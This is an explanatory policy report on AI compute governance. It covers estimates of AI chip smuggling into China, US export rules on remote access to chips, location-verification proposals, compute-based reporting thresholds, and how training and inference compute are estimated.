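The datasets above start from recorded sales, but a chip can move after its first sale. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

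Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000 H100e, and about nine-tenths of that comes from two cases. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but gives a figure of $510 million for those that reached the country. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Its figure of about 111,000 H100e is based on the difference between the chips Megaspeed imported and those Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations had not been proven in court when Epoch published its estimate.

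Epoch made two estimates. For the first, it took the number of chips in reported smuggling cases, discounted it for false or exaggerated claims, and divided by the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If 130,000 of the alleged H100e really reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 520,000. The total is 1.3 million if they detect 10%, and about 160,000 if they detect 80%.

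The detection rate therefore matters more than any single case, but the evidence for it is weak. Studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced Epoch's median estimate of 25%, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is equally easy to detect. The report also gives the top of the range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

The second estimate starts from the Chinese market, where journalists have interviewed sellers and seen contracts. The researchers multiply the number of sellers by the chips each sells in a year, then add an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. They assume there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips.

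| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| From reported cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined range starts higher than either model's own range because the researchers averaged random draws from the two models, which tends to cancel out extreme values. This is reasonable if the models' errors are independent. But some cases appear in both models, and Epoch acknowledges that chips the press found on sale in China may be the same chips as those in the Supermicro indictment. I therefore think the lower limit of 290,000 is less secure than it looks.

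Other estimates are similar, although they share methods and data. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, and Epoch modelled its second estimate on theirs. ChinaTalk used the same 2024 figure in its estimate of 452,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. That estimate is provisional, since its median for 2025 alone rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after news of the Supermicro indictment came out.

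A server rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and its manufacturer, Gigabyte, used serial numbers to trace it to a delivery in Malaysia in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement to The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and that such claims were "far-fetched", which HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* reports. One rack doesn't help much in estimating the total, but it shows that a manufacturer can sometimes identify a machine's first buyer. Gigabyte did not name the buyer publicly.

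### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records

Trade statistics offer another check, because two governments record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. Smuggled chips could appear in China's statistics because selling them is not illegal within China, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

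There are other possible explanations:

- Indirect sales. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, while Malaysia records exports by their known destination. If a Malaysian factory sells an ordinary server to a distributor in Hong Kong who sells it on to the mainland, China counts an import from Malaysia and Malaysia counts an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia makes many servers legally. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's plant in the state of Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month.
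- Goods in transit. Servers that pass through a Malaysian free-trade zone may never enter the country's export figures. In October 2026 customs officers seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million in such a zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, as reported in Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). It would take about 260 shipments of that value to account for the whole gap.
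- Broad categories. Trade figures often combine AI servers with other computers. The Taiwanese data in Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, for example, cover "computer systems" in general.
- Valuation and timing. China's import values include freight and insurance, and a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January. These effects are normally far too small to explain a sixfold difference.

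Indirect sales seem to me the most serious alternative. Data on Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would help test it, as would a list of Nvidia's Malaysian customers. The Rakyat Post reported that Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia on 30 November 2026 to disclose those customers and share its records on them.

### Proposals to check where chips are

Ansari observes that export controls assume someone can verify where a chip is after its sale but provide no way to do it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported advanced chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* explains that the bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026.

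The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act now has a good chance of becoming law.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip as possible checks. One way to use location signals is to time a chip's reply to a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replied this quickly to a server in Johor could not be in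 Shanghai. Attestations require much less engineering, but the overseer has to rely on the company's word.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm Foster's account. His account doesn't settle whether the checks would be reliable against people trying to evade them.

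Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill is too weak. She points out that in the committee's version, inspections are only one of several options and need only be "periodic". She thinks inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, because an owner who expects them can move chips beforehand. Rehman says she has no legal background, but her point about inspections seems right. She also objects to giving the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

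Reliable location checks could replace part of Epoch's assumption about detection rates with a count of chips that had moved or stopped responding. They would do little to improve the estimate of chips smuggled up to the end of 2025, because most of those were exported before any requirement for such checks. They also would not show who uses a chip. A chip in Johor could report its location correctly while running a model for a customer in Shenzhen.

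## The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to foreign companies

A company in Shenzhen can use chips in Johor without buying or moving them, and for years US export law largely left this unrestricted. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for delivery elsewhere (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this advice widely cited. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on "remote access", which generally means using chips in someone else's data centre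 over a network.

### What officials could not see

As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers may have taken some of those chips on to China. Others stayed in local data centres and served Chinese customers, which appeared to be legal. Import figures look the same in both cases. Cloud companies did not publish how much computing power their Chinese customers rented, so Chinese companies could be using well over the roughly 5% of the world's AI compute that Epoch AI estimates they own.

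Associated Press (2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. Megaspeed is also one of the two large alleged cases behind Epoch's smuggling estimate. Comparing its imports with the chips at its sites can suggest that some chips have left, but only its customer accounts could show who is using the ones that remain.

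Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times account summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign parties. The listing does not prove the smuggling allegations.

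### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency is still collecting public comments. The text uses "super intelligence" where most documents use "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.

Accounts of the rule's dates differ. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, while most accounts give 16 November. The Associated Press reported that the rule took effect immediately, but its text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it was published there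 on 19 November.

The main requirement applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, outside the United States. They need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Being aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre counts as knowing. BIS will decide applications case by case.

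The requirement can also apply long after the sale. If a data centre in Johor installs chips for German customers and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" within Malaysia, although the chips do not move. The operator therefore needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. Operators that were already providing this much computing power to covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

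### The ceiling of 12 million

BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates from the manufacturer's figures for each chip:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate (trillions per second) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 989.5 by two operations and 8 bits gives 15,832 per chip, so 758 H100s exceed the ceiling of 12 million. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s are enough.

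This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of frontier AI, less than 0.05% of what Epoch estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2025. 758 H100s and their supporting equipment need about 1.1 megawatts, based on the power draw Epoch derived from CoreWeave's figures, whereas BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

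A customer just below the ceiling could still train a modest model. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, the 6 × 10²³ FLOP that AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 would take a little over three weeks. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which some American laws use to define a frontier model, would take more than ten years.

BIS adds up the computing power available to all covered companies at a data centre. Ten Chinese start-ups that each rent 100 H100s at the same site would together exceed the ceiling. BIS also counts "linked data centers" together. These share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough to link them. A large cloud company may therefore have to add up the computing power available to its Chinese customers across many countries. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies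 consider separating the capacity they provide to covered customers from the rest.

The rule counts chips by data centre rather than by customer, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers, 3,500 in total, without any provider crossing the ceiling. No provider could see the total from its own accounts. Splitting the chips makes it harder to train one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but it would hardly affect small experiments or inference. BIS might treat the five sites as linked if it found out that the company had connected them to train a single model.

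### Checks on customers and their owners

A chip supplier must be able to show that it did not know of a prohibited use. BIS therefore expects it to obtain, and be able to produce, information about the foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks. These checks must establish whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS included ownership so that companies could not avoid the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before proceeding.

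Associated Press summarised this, broadly correctly, as a requirement for overseas data centres that serve companies in the listed countries to identify their end users. The information does not automatically go to the government. The data centre identifies its customers and gives evidence of its checks to its supplier, which must have it ready for BIS.

The rule also covers indirect access through an intermediary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a licence is also required when someone uses the computing power to train or supply models for companies in the listed countries. For example, a data centre might rent 5,000 chips to a genuine Singaporean firm that trains a model and sells it to a client in Shenzhen. To comply, the data centre would need to know about the sale as well as the firm's ownership. Herbert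 Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators enough information about their customers' customers.

### Five countries and two exemptions

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities.

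Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports list the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the date, and the type, TPP and quantity of the chips. A licence is still needed if an American company's data centre in Malaysia provides Chinese customers with more than the permitted amount of computing power.

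The other main exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance could use rented chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok users without its provider needing a licence under the data-centre provision. The exemption would not cover training a chatbot, because systems that generate new content do not qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the customer must use the system only for recommendations. But the same chips can be used to recommend videos or train a chatbot, and a customer's account does not show which use is taking place.

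### Who the customer is and what it computes

The rule should make it clearer who rents large amounts of computing power abroad, but officials will receive different parts of that information in different ways.

| Information | Who has to find it out | How BIS can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips supplied to American-owned companies in the five countries | Chip or server supplier | Monthly report |
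| Whether a foreign data centre's customers have owners in the listed countries | Data centre, then its supplier | Licence application or request |
| How much computing power those customers can use | Data centre | Licence application or request |
| Whether a customer uses the chips only for recommendations | Supplier | Report claiming the exemption |
| What other customers compute | Usually nobody | No regular source |

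Monthly reports cover only American-owned recipients, which probably worry BIS least. For other companies in the five countries, officials will see applications for the chips. A data centre elsewhere that stays below the ceiling may never appear in BIS's files unless an official requests its supplier's records. None of this information will be public by default, so outside analysts such as those at Epoch may learn little from the rule.

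Like the H100-equivalent, TPP measures only capacity. Two companies with 1,000 H100s each would look the same in a licence application based on TPP, even if one were training a new model and the other answering questions from shoppers. BIS could ask applicants about purpose, but a description written before the work starts is weak evidence of how the chips are later used.

### Earlier proposals for know-your-customer checks

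*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require compute providers to check their customers as banks do. Providers would identify customers who use more than a set amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk cases. The government would adjust this threshold over time so that the rules cover only frontier development.

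Egan and Heim argued that controls on rented compute can be more precise than controls on chip sales. A seller loses practical control of a chip after delivering it, whereas a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time. The November rule uses this advantage only indirectly, because it relies on threatening to withhold future chips to make the cloud company act.

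*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that compute providers keep AI systems secure, keep records, verify what customers do and act against violations. It argued that providers can tell whether a large job is training or inference, and how much compute it has used, from non-confidential information they largely have already. The November rule makes data centres keep records and turn some customers away, but it does little to make them carry out the verification the paper proposed, which would have covered what customers compute.

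BIS had already used the idea in a limited way. Its January 2026 rule on licensed chip sales to China requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

### Privacy, cost and evasion

Checking who owns a company does not require anyone to read its data, so the threat to personal privacy is small. Commercial secrecy is a more serious concern, because a data centre operator may have to reveal facts about its customers to a chip supplier that also has interests in the cloud business, as Nvidia does through its investment in Lambda. BIS could reduce this risk by letting operators send customer names directly to the government and give suppliers only a confirmation.

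Investigating the ownership of large customers looks affordable for providers. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, a customer renting 758 H100s would pay about $13 million a year, enough for the provider to afford the check. Small customers are more of a burden because BIS counts all covered companies together, so a provider can't safely ignore those that rent a few dozen chips each. Providers could ask small customers for a simple declaration and run full checks only when the declared total approached the ceiling. This would reduce the work but make cheating easier.

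Shell companies are the hardest problem for the checks. A Chinese developer could rent through a new firm in Singapore whose registered owner is a local nominee. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that a provider must now establish both who signs the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing. A provider may learn only the first from a company register. BIS's presumption of knowledge helps against a data centre that refuses to provide information, but much less against one that passes on convincing false documents. Payment records and login locations, which a provider usually has, could expose some shells.

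The United States will also find it hard to enforce the rule against some providers. The rule applies to covered chips anywhere abroad, even inside a foreign-made server, but American officials cannot enter a data centre in Malaysia at will. Their main threat is to stop future chip supplies, which matters much more to a company that is still expanding than to one that already has the chips it needs. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may also face consequences, including import restrictions. An operator that uses only Chinese-designed chips has less to lose from any of these measures.

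National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 800 H100s in Virginia without its provider needing a licence under this rule. American officials can, however, obtain records more easily in Virginia than in Johor.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may not have the legal authority for every part of the rule. The Remote Access Security Act would expressly extend export controls to remote access through cloud services. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced it in 2025 and the House has passed it, but it has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

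WilmerHale observes that BIS had pressed for the act, apparently because it thought it needed the additional authority. A company that challenged the rule could cite this history and the earlier advice about cloud services. The part of the rule that applies to suppliers looks more secure than the part that applies to an operator whose chips stay where they are, because it still concerns an export of chips.

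BIS also claims that some renting was already illegal before November 2026. It says the 2023 controls applied if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies that broke them should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Self-reports could give officials their first detailed evidence of how much Chinese companies rented, but an operator that doubts BIS's interpretation has little reason to report itself.

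Congress may go further than BIS. Lau and colleagues report that a revised version of another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Lawmakers have been considering adding its provisions to the annual defence bill.

### Malaysia's plan

Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

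The declared number of chips and the site's power use are more useful together than separately. At Epoch's estimated power draw, a data centre that declared 10,000 H100s should use nearly 15 megawatts when the chips are busy. If it used only 5 megawatts for months, inspectors would have reason to ask whether the chips were idle, awaiting installation or somewhere else. The comparison would be less reliable at a site with several kinds of chip, so operators would need to declare each chip's model as well as the total number.

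If Malaysia shares power and import figures, they could help BIS check whether a data centre's account of its capacity is plausible, though they would not identify who rents the chips. The declared imports could also be compared with the customer list requested from Nvidia.

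## Reporting rules triggered by training compute

The November 2026 rule requires data centres to find out who rents their chips, but for most customers it doesn't require anyone to find out what the chips compute. An earlier American policy sought that information from developers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information about the largest training runs and the largest groups of AI chips. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

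### Who had to report

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), placed duties on two groups. The first was companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These are broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of weights, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Their developers had to tell the government about:

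- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against attack
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or finding flaws in software

The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models. They had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

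The order set thresholds that applied until Commerce chose its own. The reporting rules covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. They covered a cluster if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and together could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training.

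The order did not specify which of a chip's processing rates to use when measuring its threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes about 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit rate, or about 100,000 at their 16-bit rate, which is half as fast. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its maximum, would complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in 29 days. The November 2026 rule starts at a far smaller scale, 758 H100s, but only for customers from the listed countries.

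The order also required Commerce to propose rules on the foreign customers of American cloud companies. The companies would have had to report any foreign customer that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model on a cluster that met the size threshold, and to obtain similar reports from their foreign resellers. Those reports would have revealed what a customer was computing.

### The 2024 survey and the proposed quarterly reports

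BIS began with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies about the industries that support national defence. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the survey required companies "to share with us every time they train a new large language model", according to an article republished by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

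In September 2024 BIS proposed making this a regular duty. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), companies would email BIS every January, April, July and October with a list of any training runs or clusters above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that later had nothing to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing.

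BIS also tightened some definitions by counting fine-tuning as training and a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second but dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so an owner could not avoid reporting by splitting a fast-linked cluster between two buildings.

The expected reporting burden was small. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. BIS also noted that the 10²⁶ threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use, so officials would at first have learned more from the reports about plans and clusters than about existing models.

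Under the proposal, officials could have learned of a training run only after it had finished. If a cluster at the reporting threshold can complete a 10²⁶-operation run in 29 days, a developer could decide on a run in late April and finish it before the July notice. The proposal also did not set up regular checks of what companies reported, although the Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony.

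By October 2024 companies had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department did not name the companies or give any of their figures, so outside analysts learned almost nothing from the reports. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

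### What remains after the revocation

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the reporting requirements as revoked together with the order. The quarterly rule was still a proposal at the time. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows it still on the government's list of planned rules in September 2025, at the "final rule stage", but being on that list does not require anyone to report. The information companies gave Commerce in 2024 describes models and clusters that they have since replaced or enlarged.

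The federal government now receives only fragments of the same information:

- **Chips sent abroad.** The monthly reports under the November 2026 rule cover chips for American-owned companies in five countries. They do not cover training runs or clusters inside the United States. According to Holland & Knight, the same rule removed an export control on model weights, and with it the prospect of licence applications showing who was sending weights abroad.
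- **Voluntary arrangements.** Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, expands voluntary oversight of advanced models and stops short of licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The administration had not published its framework for these models by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was unclear which models it covered.
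- **Bills.** Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which large developers would report major safety incidents to Commerce. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build new models. Neither is law.

Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms that no comprehensive federal AI law exists, although several states have their own AI laws, some with a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer that fills a Texas data centre with 100,000 H100s therefore appears to have no general duty to tell the federal government how large the cluster is or what it trains there.

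### How to estimate training compute

A developer can read its training compute from its logs, and anyone else can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Developers measure text data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

To process one token, a model multiplies each active parameter (a weight it uses for that token) by a number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter. In training, the software must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore:

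training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, which is why the formula refers to active parameters. Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than twice the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer additional duties. It is about a quarter of the US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach the US threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need 83 trillion training tokens. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, out of a world stock of perhaps 300 trillion.

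If the number of parameters or tokens is secret, an analyst can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. About 25,000 H100s running for 28 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate would also perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. But an outsider usually has to guess that percentage. At 30% the estimate falls to 1.8 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it rises to 3 × 10²⁵.

### Inference and the thresholds

Running a finished model requires only the forward calculation, so the estimate is simpler:

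inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The model in the example uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it generates. After 60 trillion tokens, it has used 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, as many as its training took. A service that generated 200 billion tokens a day would reach that total in 300 days. A model of any size matches its training compute once it has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on, because training uses three times as much compute per token as inference.

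Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares how three regimes treat this compute.

| Regime | Training threshold | Status in September 2026 | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Not counted |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked | Not counted |
| UK code of practice for frontier AI | Comparable, less prescriptive | Emerging, not statutory | Not counted |

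Only one of the three is binding law, and the comparison leaves out the American state laws. "Not counted" is also slightly too strong for the executive order, which required owners to report any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, even one used mostly for inference. The report would have revealed the capacity available for inference, but not how much of it the owner used for that purpose.

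Ansari then rates 20 measures for governing inference, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. This rating reflects whether the technology exists and is little evidence that a regulator could rely on it. The measures work when the deployer cooperates and users have low to medium skill, but none is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, while controls on the platform around it, such as a provider's power to close an account, can survive.

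The ratings depend partly on one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 measures, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The evidence came from four commercial providers, so the results apply less well to open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

Providers that charge by the token already count tokens, so they could multiply the total by the model's number of active parameters and report the result with little extra work. Resellers would have to supply their own token counts, and developers would have to log their internal use separately because it isn't billed. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does, but a monthly total would reveal very little about any one user.

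It is less clear how an overseer should use such a total. Sixty trillion tokens use the same amount of compute whether they contain recipes and homework help or attempts to break into computers. Total inference compute mostly measures how popular a model is. The most compute that one customer can use on a single task might better indicate what the model can do for that customer.

### Thresholds as a first filter

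Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why compute is convenient to regulate. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power. A few companies dominate important steps in making the chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. Sastry and colleagues add that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". That is true for a developer with complete logs but much less so for outsiders, as the width of Epoch AI's ranges shows.

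A compute threshold can also be applied before a model exists. Developers plan their chips, parameters and data in advance, so they know roughly how many operations a training run will take, but nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. A high threshold also exempts nearly everyone who trains smaller models. A start-up that uses 10²² operations to train a translation model can tell that it is exempt without legal advice.

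The EU uses its threshold as a presumption, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials with limited staff a clear place to start.

Critics doubt that a fixed compute threshold will keep capturing the right models, partly because better algorithms and data let developers get the same ability from less compute. If the compute required halved every year, a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and fall below the American reporting threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies train models above it. The threshold would therefore cover more ordinary large models while missing efficient ones that matched the old frontier. Executive Order 14110 required Commerce to update its thresholds regularly for this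 reason, but the order was revoked before Commerce had completed a revision.

Specialised models cause a similar problem because, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, they can be dangerous even when trained with little compute. The order's lower threshold for biology was a sensible response, but officials can only set such thresholds for dangers they have already thought of.

The most serious objection is that training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses to reason at run time. A developer can have a model work through a problem at length, or try it many times and keep the best answer. If the example model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, it uses 100 times as much compute on that question, but its training total stays the same. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability which needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers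 at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at run time. Caputo argued in January 2025 that returns from ever-larger initial training runs seemed to be diminishing, and that the EU's wording, which refers to compute used for training, would have to be read very broadly to cover reasoning models.

Post-training, the further training after the initial run, makes it harder to separate training from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes practice answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Writing the answers is inference, but its purpose is training. Suppose the example model writes 10 trillion tokens of practice answers and trains on all of them. At two operations per parameter to write each token and six to learn from it, this adds 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that left out the writing would count only 1.2 × 10²⁵.

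Firms can count the initial run differently too. The table applies several methods to the example model.

| Method | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Standard formula | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Multiplication and addition counted as one operation | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Standard formula plus steps repeated to save memory | up to 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Standard formula plus practice answers, written and learned from | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
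| Standard formula plus 60 trillion tokens of inference | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |

The choice does not change this model's legal position, since every total falls between the European and American thresholds. It would matter for a model closer to either threshold. For example, a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations by the standard formula could pass the American threshold of 10²⁶ if its developer counted the repeated steps.

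BIS's proposal would have settled how to count a multiplication and an addition, but it was less clear about whether to combine the operations from different training stages. The executive order referred to the compute used to train a model, while the proposal referred to a training run above 10²⁶ operations and defined a run as "any process" by which a model learns. A developer that spent 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the initial run and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning might have argued that it had done two runs, each below the threshold, even though together they exceeded it.

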